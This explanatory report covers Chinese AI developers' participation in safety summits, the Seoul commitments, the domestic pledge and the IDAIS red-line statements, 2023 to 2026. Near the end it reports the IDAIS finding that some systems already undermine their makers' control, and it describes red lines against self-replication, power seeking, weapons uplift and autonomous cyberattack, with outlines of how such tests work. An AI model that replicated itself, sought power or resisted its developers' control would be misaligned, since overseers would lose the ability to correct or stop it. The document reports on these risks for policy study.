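# How Chinese AI companies take part in safety dialogues at home and abroad

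## The companies, the venues and what counts as taking part

AI safety dialogues are the meetings, joint statements and pledges through which governments, scientists and companies try to agree on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several Chinese developers have models at or near that level. Since 2023, some of them have signed safety pledges, sent people to meetings with foreign scientists and spoken at conferences in Shanghai, while others have taken little or no part.

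Foreign observers disagree about what this activity means. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes and disputes this remark, arguing that the Chinese state puts political control first. For the companies, the central question is whether their representatives express safety views to foreign audiences that they do not express at home, and the record can partly answer it.

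### The developers

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong contenders in China. Knowing nine of the Chinese companies is enough to follow the safety dialogues.

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and supplies chatbot tools to Chinese businesses, according to The Star's *China's top AI players* (2026). The US government put the company on its export blacklist in early 2025, and Zhipu went public in Hong Kong a year later. It goes by Z.ai abroad, and its exchange filings use the English name Z.AI Co., Ltd., as in the monthly share return *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). Its GLM models are strong enough to raise safety questions. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working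 attacks before users received the update.

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with its cheap and capable R1 model. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised over $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share and that the main backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that a stock-exchange filing by one indirect investor implied that the whole company was worth about 351 billion yuan. The figure in that headline is in Singapore dollars.

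Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin co-founded, makes the Kimi models. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, overtook the latest DeepSeek and Xiaomi models on a widely used index. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. MiniMax sells AI companions and video generators to consumers. It listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu, and Disney and other American studios are suing it for copyright infringement.

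The other five are older and larger. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models, which programmers worldwide adapt for their own use, though it has lately kept some models closed. Tencent runs games and social media and has a reputation for caution in AI, but it now owns a stake in DeepSeek. Baidu, the search company, launched one of China's first chatbots, Ernie, and still depends mainly on search and advertising. ByteDance owns TikTok and Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, which had over 100 million daily users in the spring of 2026. *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes an estimate that ByteDance accounts for $4 billion of the six firms' $11 billion total. Huawei develops the Pangu models, but its influence in the industry comes from its Ascend chips, the main domestic substitute for Nvidia's.

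These companies have money at stake in how foreigners see them. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the domestic market pays little for text models, so a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. The request they heard most often in Shanghai was for Washington to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this, while Huawei has accepted its own listing as permanent. A firm that wants foreign customers and removal from these lists has a reason to sound reassuring about safety when it speaks abroad, whatever its engineers think.

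### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. In English, safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. In discussions of AI, *anquan* can therefore mean preventing accidents, defending a model against hackers or keeping politically sensitive text out of its answers.

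For years senior Communist Party leaders have used a phrase that Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Choosing "safe" makes the phrase sound like a warning about systems that escape their makers, while "secure" makes it sound like a demand for national control over a strategic technology. Sheehan judges from the context that the leaders meant something close to the second. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 Shanghai conference that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

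Official translations are also inconsistent. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, has "safety" in its English title but "security" in its first principle. The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 has only *anquan* in its Chinese title, while the English version uses "AI safety and security".

Three months after that pledge, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released a standard for generative AI that lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Ten of the 17 signatories helped draft the standard, and China Media Project infers that the signatories understood the pledge in the same way. It also asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 about Taiwan's democratisation and got the answer that there was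 no such process, although Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings.

The inference goes somewhat further than the evidence. A company that helped write a compulsory standard knows what the regulator means by *anquan*, but it may have meant something else by the word in a separate, voluntary text. Context can also support the opposite reading. Sheehan observed that when the Party leadership called for AI *anquan* oversight in July 2024, the document placed the clause beside food, drug and biological safety and dealt with online content in another section.

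Graylin and colleagues heard in 2026 that regulators still mostly use *anquan* (safety or security) to mean information control, and that the leading labs treat safety more as a compliance duty than as a research priority. But they also saw the vocabulary widening. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控), meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. Speakers who use *shikong*, or who name biological weapons or cyberattacks, are being much more specific than those who praise *anquan*.

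### Four kinds of venue

Intergovernmental summits include the series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and meetings of the G7 and the United Nations. The host government or the UN decides whom to invite. Ministers and heads of government speak, and lately company chiefs do too. When France hosted the G7 at Évian in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI, along with several startups, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It mentions no Chinese developer among the guests, so a Chinese company may be absent from such a meeting only because it was not invited. States sign the declarations, which commit even them to little. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, which China joined, put no new requirements on anyone.

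A company can take part by signing an industry pledge, without making a speech. The two most important pledges are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Chinese pledge of December 2024. The British and South Korean governments gathered signatures for the Seoul pledge. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body, gathered them for the Chinese one, with backing from the government research institute CAICT. Signing commits a company to certain practices, such as testing its models, but both pledges are voluntary, and a company that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation. By contrast, the regulator's rules require a company to file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before launching it in China.

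Scientists' dialogues bring together researchers from China and elsewhere, usually in private. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose meetings end in a signed joint statement. The organisers choose the participants, who are mostly senior academics, with an occasional executive. Participants sign in their own names, and their signatures do not bind their employers. Only their standing among the other participants holds them to the statement.

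The largest Chinese state-backed conference is the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July. In 2026 the foreign ministry, the planning agency and the ministries for industry, education and science organised it with the Shanghai government. Officials announced more than 1,400 guests and over 140 forums. Samm Sacks, a China specialist who described the event for DigiChina, found officials and academics giving the leadership speeches in one building while companies showed their products to crowds across the street. In Sacks's account, companies interpret the signals in those speeches and may profit from following them. The notable signatories in 2026 were the 29 countries that founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, and their signatures placed no duties on AI developers.

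The kinds of venue overlap. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, at the Paris summit in February 2025. Closed workshops on the sidelines of WAIC resemble scientists' dialogues.

### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats also classify dialogues by who takes part. Track 1 dialogues are between officials. Track 1.5 dialogues bring together officials and private experts, and the officials can often speak more freely than they could in a negotiation. Track 2 dialogues are for private experts alone. Company employees count as private experts, so they can take part in Track 1.5 dialogues and in Track 2 dialogues such as IDAIS.

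A meeting that its organisers describe as Track 2 may include Chinese participants who used to be officials or who will report to officials. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, and CnAISDA gives a prominent place to Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These links to the state are often part of the attraction for foreign participants, who hope that their arguments will reach the government.

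Closed meetings also leave little detail on record. Many follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The account by Graylin and colleagues similarly attributes many remarks to unnamed "lab leaders" and "interlocutors". Such reports are useful for showing the general mood among Chinese developers, but they cannot show that a particular executive said one thing to foreigners in private and another in public in China.

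### A ladder of participation

"Taking part" can mean anything from appearing on a list to publishing test results. Six rungs keep the cases apart:

1. Being named on a guest list or in a list of contributors. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* credits two people from Alibaba Cloud among those who supplied content or comments. Whether Alibaba agrees with the report is another matter.
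2. Attending. Somebody from the company was there, perhaps only to listen.
3. Speaking. There are words to quote, and the language and the audience matter as much as the topic.
4. Signing as an individual.
5. Signing for the company.
6. Publishing evidence of compliance, such as test results or a safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

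Each higher level of participation gives outsiders more to check, and the highest is hard to meet. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This claim is specific and relevant, but outsiders can't verify it from a news report. Sheehan found in 2024 that Chinese safety research came largely from universities and that the leading companies published little of it compared with their American counterparts.

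The fourth and fifth rungs are easy to confuse, and Zhipu has taken part at both. In March 2024 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an IDAIS statement in Beijing on red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should ever have. Two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Zhang's personal signature suggests that someone with power over a leading lab takes extreme risks seriously, or at least wants eminent scientists to think so. It doesn't require Zhipu's staff to do anything, and a successor could ignore it.

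A company's signature is weaker evidence of what its founder believes than the founder's own signature. The company may sign because its competitors did, because a state-backed body asked, or because its lawyers saw no risk. But a company can be held to the text after its chief executive has left, and it usually promises things that outsiders can look for later. A founder's personal signature is therefore no substitute for a corporate promise.

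Comparing statements made at home and abroad requires similar care, because location is a poor guide to audience. Zhang signed the red-line statement in Beijing alongside foreign scientists, and WAIC takes place in Shanghai but seeks to attract foreign guests. Silence at home is also hard to interpret. Sheehan notes that Chinese business leaders have less appetite for public policy debate than American ones, and less influence over it, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies. The strongest evidence of a double message would be the same person saying different things about the same risk to foreign and Chinese audiences at about the same time.

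### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

Sheehan's account supplies most of the entries up to July 2024, and Tanner and colleagues most of those for the summer of 2026.

- June 2023: The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence holds a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists.
- October 2023: IDAIS meets for the first time. Xi introduces a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control.
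- November 2023: China attends the Bletchley summit and signs its declaration.
- March 2024: IDAIS meets in Beijing, and Zhang Peng signs the red-line statement.
- May 2024: Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments.
- July 2024: Safety gets its largest Chinese platform so far at WAIC. Weeks later the Party leadership calls for AI safety oversight.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, sign the domestic pledge.
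- February 2025: Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA at the Paris summit, as the newsletter AI Safety in China recorded.
- July 2025: At WAIC, Premier Li Qiang proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- January 2026: Zhipu and MiniMax go public in Hong Kong.
- February 2026: India hosts the next summit in the Bletchley series, in New Delhi.
- July 2026: All 193 UN member states meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Moonshot releases Kimi K3 just before WAIC, where Xi gives the keynote for the first time.
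- October 2026: Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro.

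## Western-led summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit of the Bletchley series in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026.

The official attendance lists for Bletchley and Seoul name Alibaba and Tencent, but neither company has signed the Seoul commitments, the main company pledge of the series. The three Chinese companies that did sign, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, appear on neither list. 01.AI develops open-source language models. Its founder is Kai-fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

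| Company | On the Bletchley list | On the Seoul list | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Not signed |
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | Not signed |
| Zhipu | No | No | Signed May 2024 |
| MiniMax | No | No | Added February 2025 |
| 01.AI | No | No | Added February 2025 |
| Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot | No | No | Not signed |

Both lists name organisations and no individuals, so they give no clue to the rank of the people whom Alibaba and Tencent sent.

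### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists about 40 companies and related bodies as confirmed attendees, and Alibaba and Tencent are the only Chinese ones. It lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, under academia and civil society. Reuters reported before the summit that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, would lead the Chinese delegation, joined by representatives of Alibaba and Tencent. People who travel with a vice minister are unlikely to depart far from their government's position.

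On the first day the participants split into eight roundtables, and the British hosts published each chair's summary in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances in AI. Its participants concluded, among other things, that a developer cannot withdraw an openly released model after discovering that it has dangerous capabilities. This matters to Alibaba, which has released Qwen models openly, but the summaries don't attribute remarks to any participant, so they don't show whether Alibaba's representative sat at that table or objected.

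The hosts also asked less of the Chinese companies than of the American ones. Before the summit, the British government asked seven companies for safety policies covering nine areas, according to the forum post *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government published links to all their policies. Alibaba and Tencent published nothing for Bletchley, but this does not show that they refused, because they were not among the seven.

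A smaller group met on the second day and agreed on a plan for testing new models. Under the plan, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), developers and governments would work together to test models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments would make sure outside evaluations took place and share the results where they safely could. The statement lists ten governments and the European Union, along with ten companies, from Amazon Web Services to xAI. It does not list China or any Chinese company.

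Reuters's *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023) collected several possible explanations for China's absence from the text. The Chinese science ministry said that Wu had in fact attended the second-day meeting, but declined to say why China had not backed the testing proposal. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be appropriate for China. Others speculated that Britain wanted to present a united front, or that Wu was too junior for the official photograph. These explanations concern governments, but the statement refers to bringing together governments and the developers "within their countries", so a company whose government stayed out had no obvious way to take part.

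### Seoul, May 2024

At the Seoul summit, leaders met by video on 21 May and ministers met in person the next day. China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Selected companies used the leaders' session to present the safety measures they had taken since Bletchley.

Tencent is the only Chinese company on the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and Alibaba is no longer listed. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also includes Tencent among the companies present at the ministers' meeting, so its attendance is more certain than it would be from a guest list alone.

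On the first day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names the other 15. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The rest were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. Inflection AI is also missing from the participants list, so companies did not have to be in Seoul to sign.

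The announcement carried a comment from Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, the only Chinese executive with a statement on record from the first two summits. Zhang wrote that artificial general intelligence brings a responsibility for safety and that developers must "align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". He mentioned no particular danger, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and no existing Zhipu policy. Anna Makanju of OpenAI, by contrast, could point to a framework that the company had adopted the year before. The remarks from Abu Dhabi's G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were as general as Zhang's.

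Yi Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Concordia AI founder Brian Tse, who all work in China, also endorsed the commitments in the same press release. Yi Zeng commented on the substance in more detail than Zhang Peng, asking for thresholds that would guarantee human control and be compatible across companies and countries. This fits Sheehan's observation that academics play a larger part than business leaders in China's public debate on AI policy.

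All these comments appeared in English in a foreign government's press release. Yang's *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (2024) covered the summit for China Daily's global edition, also in English. Neither publication shows what Zhipu told a Chinese audience about its new obligations.

A day after the company announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a joint statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity. China attended their meeting but, according to the Japanese ministry's list, did not adopt the statement. Zhipu, a Chinese company, had signed the company pledge that two foreign governments brokered, so it cannot simply have been copying its government's position. Beijing may have regarded a voluntary company pledge as harmless, or may have paid it little attention.

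The summit also produced a second company pledge, the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", in which firms including Samsung and Google promised to "minimize risks" while continuing to develop the technology, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Of the two, only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments require companies to set thresholds and publish a framework.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

The commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), have eight numbered paragraphs. They amount to a procedure that each company designs for itself and then follows.

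As a first step, the company must assess the risks of each frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside test results, including those from independent evaluators and the company's home government.

Next the company sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced. It has to explain how it chose them, give concrete examples and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. A company might decide, for example, that a model crosses a threshold if it would enable someone without training in biology to produce a dangerous virus. The commitments don't specify any such danger. The company chooses, with advice from "trusted actors", as long as it is possible to assess whether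 a model has crossed the threshold.

The company must then describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds. It can make a model refuse certain requests, or guard unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against theft.

The fourth paragraph requires a company to have an explicit process for when a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue developing or releasing the model only if it judges that the remaining risk, after safeguards, is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A dangerous capability therefore does not trigger that promise if the company judges its own safeguards to be sufficient.

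To support this procedure, signatories also agree to keep improving their methods, assign staff and resources to the work, and explain whether outsiders help assess the risks. They must report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, though they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details. They also affirm current good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

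All signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. This was the only promise with a deadline, and the others depend on it because outsiders can't tell whether a company's models have crossed its thresholds until the company publishes them.

Several features of the text made it easier for a Chinese company to sign. "Home government" means the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. Zhipu therefore committed to share any confidential details with Beijing, and its signature gave British or American officials no right to inspect its models. A company's thresholds should be in line with international agreements its home government has joined, which for China included the Bletchley Declaration. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a developer slightly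 behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualify yet.

The commitments also lack detail on open-weight models. They include protection of unreleased weights but set no specific duties for weights that a company deliberately releases. A developer can't add a safeguard to every copy of a model after releasing it openly, so it would have to apply its thresholds with particular care before release, which the commitments do not spell out.

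### Why only Zhipu signed at first

Singer (2025), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the British and South Korean organisers sought signatures from Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. They had realised that a global pledge needed firms from the world's second AI power. At Bletchley, the hosts had requested policies only from Western companies. Singer adds that the low turnout of Chinese signatories at Seoul did not necessarily come from a lack of interest. Distance does not explain why Tencent did not sign, since it had someone at the summit.

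The documented record goes no further. Singer does not name the companies that the organisers approached or quote any of them on their reasons, so any explanation of those reasons is an inference, either Singer's or one drawn from the circumstances.

One possible reason Tencent and Alibaba did not sign in May is that the thresholds looked too restrictive. The Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after a crackdown on technology companies did lasting damage, and a promise to halt development in some circumstances would have fitted badly with that message. Singer gives this as a reason why the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 puts less weight on red lines than the Seoul text does. Extending it to Tencent and Alibaba's decisions in May is a plausible inference, but nobody from either company confirms it in Singer's account.

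Singer also describes a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before joining the international one. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, came two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. If companies follow the same pattern, the larger ones may have been waiting for a Chinese text. The domestic pledge came seven months after Seoul, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei all signed it. They have not gone on to join the Seoul commitments, as the pattern would predict they should, so it explains their initial delay better than their continued absence.

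The best clue to why Zhipu signed is that Zhang, its chief executive, had signed the scientists' statement on red lines in Beijing two months earlier. He was therefore already familiar with the idea that some capabilities should make a developer stop. Zhipu also had something to gain. Singer ranks it third in market share among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses, and the pledge placed it on a short list with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Tencent and Alibaba had little need for that recognition. Still, neither Zhang's comment nor the British announcement gives the company's reasons. If Zhipu hoped that signing would reassure Washington, it was disappointed, because it was put on an export blacklist within a year.

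### Paris, February 2025

In late January 2025, with DeepSeek's R1 in the headlines, Singer called the coming Paris summit a chance for more Chinese companies to join the Seoul commitments. On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the British government added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two American ones, Nvidia and Magic, as MLex reported. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) confirms that organisations joined on that date. The total number of signatories rose from 16 to 20, and the number of Chinese companies from one to three.

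DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were not among the additions. Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the three Chinese signatories, but those investments did not commit them to anything regarding their own models.

MiniMax's and 01.AI's reasons for signing are as unclear as Zhipu's. The British technology ministry did not answer MLex's questions, and the update came without ceremony. The timing also weakened the two companies' commitments, because signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which was only a weekend away. In its undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, still listed all three Chinese signatories among those without a published framework.

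These additions, which were late signatures to an older text, are the closest that a Chinese company is known to have come to joining a company-level pledge at Paris. The British lists of participants cover only Bletchley and Seoul, and it is unclear which Chinese companies went to Paris or whether any signed something new there. Chinese institutions did use the summit to launch CnAISDA.

Discussion of thresholds continued in Paris, in a smaller session held by the British AI Security Institute and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. People from aviation and nuclear power exchanged views with AI specialists there. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* mentions Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that took part. On the same day as the additions to the Seoul list, the OECD opened a tool for companies to report on their compliance with a G7 code of conduct for AI. MLex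 names OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google as supporters of the tool. China is not a member of the G7, so Chinese developers had less reason to use it.

### From safety to "action" and "impact"

The first summit had "safety" in its name, but France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and India called the next one the AI Impact Summit. The focus had begun to shift earlier, in Seoul, where the organisers gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The programme, published as the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), called for some participants in the leaders' session to report on both the safety of their models and their support for innovation and inclusivity. Ministers discussed energy use, jobs and misinformation.

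Demands on companies became more specific up to the Paris summit, but had no deadline after it. Bletchley's hosts asked seven firms to describe their policies. Six months later, in Seoul, 16 firms agreed to write down the conditions under which they would stop, and to publish the result by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul text sets no later date. Signatories must publicly explain any change in their approach, but they don't have to present a framework or progress report at later summits, so a company that missed the Paris deadline faced no new one in New Delhi a year later.

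The wider agenda probably suited Chinese developers. A company that gives away capable models and looks for customers abroad can comfortably discuss access and economic benefits without promising to withhold a model. It is uncertain whether Chinese companies used this opportunity in New Delhi, or whether any of them joined a company-level pledge there. The Seoul list appears not to have grown. The British page was last changed on 7 February 2025, a year before the Indian summit.

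## Scientists' dialogues and the red-line statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced five joint statements since 2023, all signed by both Chinese and foreign experts. Seven of the 106 signatures on the first four came from employees or owners of Chinese companies. The scientists named particular things that no AI system should ever do, so an executive who signs one of these statements endorses more than safety in general. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, let each company choose its own thresholds.

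### How an IDAIS meeting works

Four senior scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The American research group FAR.AI organised the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and a British foundation. Its notice, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), describes the aim as laying the foundations for cooperation against worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

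The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, now runs the series. The forum began in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). A local partner usually helps host the dialogues. In China these partners have been research institutions: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2024, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025.

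The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS, though the labs' employees may sign the statements. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, an American charity, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues.

The organisers invite a core of computer scientists who return year after year, along with governance scholars, former politicians and diplomats, a few serving officials and the occasional executive. The participants draft a statement from their discussions. In Venice, for example, they based it on the first day's sessions on warning thresholds, verification and government safety institutes. The organisers print each signatory's job title under their name.

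The wording of these statements can change late. Nathan Gardels, co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, printed a version of the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In that version, independent safety research funds would eventually equal a third of AI research and development spending. The archived text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), has "a significant fraction" instead.

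IDAIS publishes its statements in Chinese as well as English, so executives who sign them are addressing audiences both at home and abroad.

IDAIS participants usually present their finished statements to officials and executives, and this is how company leaders have mostly encountered IDAIS. In Beijing, participants met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic. Lee is not among the signatories of the Beijing statement. 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments eleven months after the Beijing meeting, but no available evidence connects the two events. After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists again presented their statement to officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies.

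### The five statements

The organisers published the Oxford statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Its text appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, Russell's centre. The signatories warned that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also proposed red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but did not say what the lines should be.

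The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced five red lines, and the Venice meeting that September worked on how to enforce them. The signatories in Venice wanted each developer to show its own government that its systems would not cross those lines. They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Outside auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Governments could shut companies from non-compliant countries out of their markets.

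In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai, just before the World AI Conference, to discuss AI deception. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) observes that the earlier statements had treated most dangers as still in the future. This time the signatories wrote that some systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

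Another dialogue followed at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the resulting statement in Chinese and English. The statement focuses on misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, and warns about loss of control only at the end. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They called for thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay. They said these should rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

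The London text affects Chinese developers more directly than the earlier texts did. It singles out open-weight releases because nobody can reverse them. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their leading models. The text also urges developers of open-weight models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from their training data, which is one of the few safeguards that might still work after the weights are public.

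### The Beijing red lines

The five lines are in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose signatories described the list as incomplete. Each line describes a specific danger, so it does not matter here that *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Under the statement, developers would have to show by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross a line. It does not prescribe particular tests, so the methods below come partly from later documents and partly from what the statement's wording implies.

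**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the ban applies to what a system can do, a model could breach it in a laboratory without escaping. Evaluators could give a model access to its own weights and spare computers inside a sealed network, then check whether it starts a second copy. Self-improvement is harder to judge because developers now use AI in their own research, and a person may have approved a project without approving every step.

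**Power seeking.** No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This line concerns behaviour, and its scope depends mostly on the word "unduly", which is undefined. An AI agent that runs an online shop, for example, needs accounts, passwords and some money. To find a breach, a developer would have to record what its agents do and look for permissions or funds that the task did not require. Testing before release can help, but a model may behave differently once it has real accounts.

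**Assisting weapon development.** Under this red line, no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Researchers can measure this increase with an "uplift" study, in which two groups attempt the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet. The difference in their results is the model's contribution, though someone must still decide how large a difference counts as substantial. The London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI substantially improved people's written plans for virology experiments.

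**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to autonomously carry out an attack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. A model that advises a criminal does not cross this line if the criminal carries out the attack. Evaluators can have a model attack a simulated company network and estimate the damage from the access it gains. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 showed part of this ability in its Firefox attacks, but they do not establish that it could complete a damaging attack by itself.

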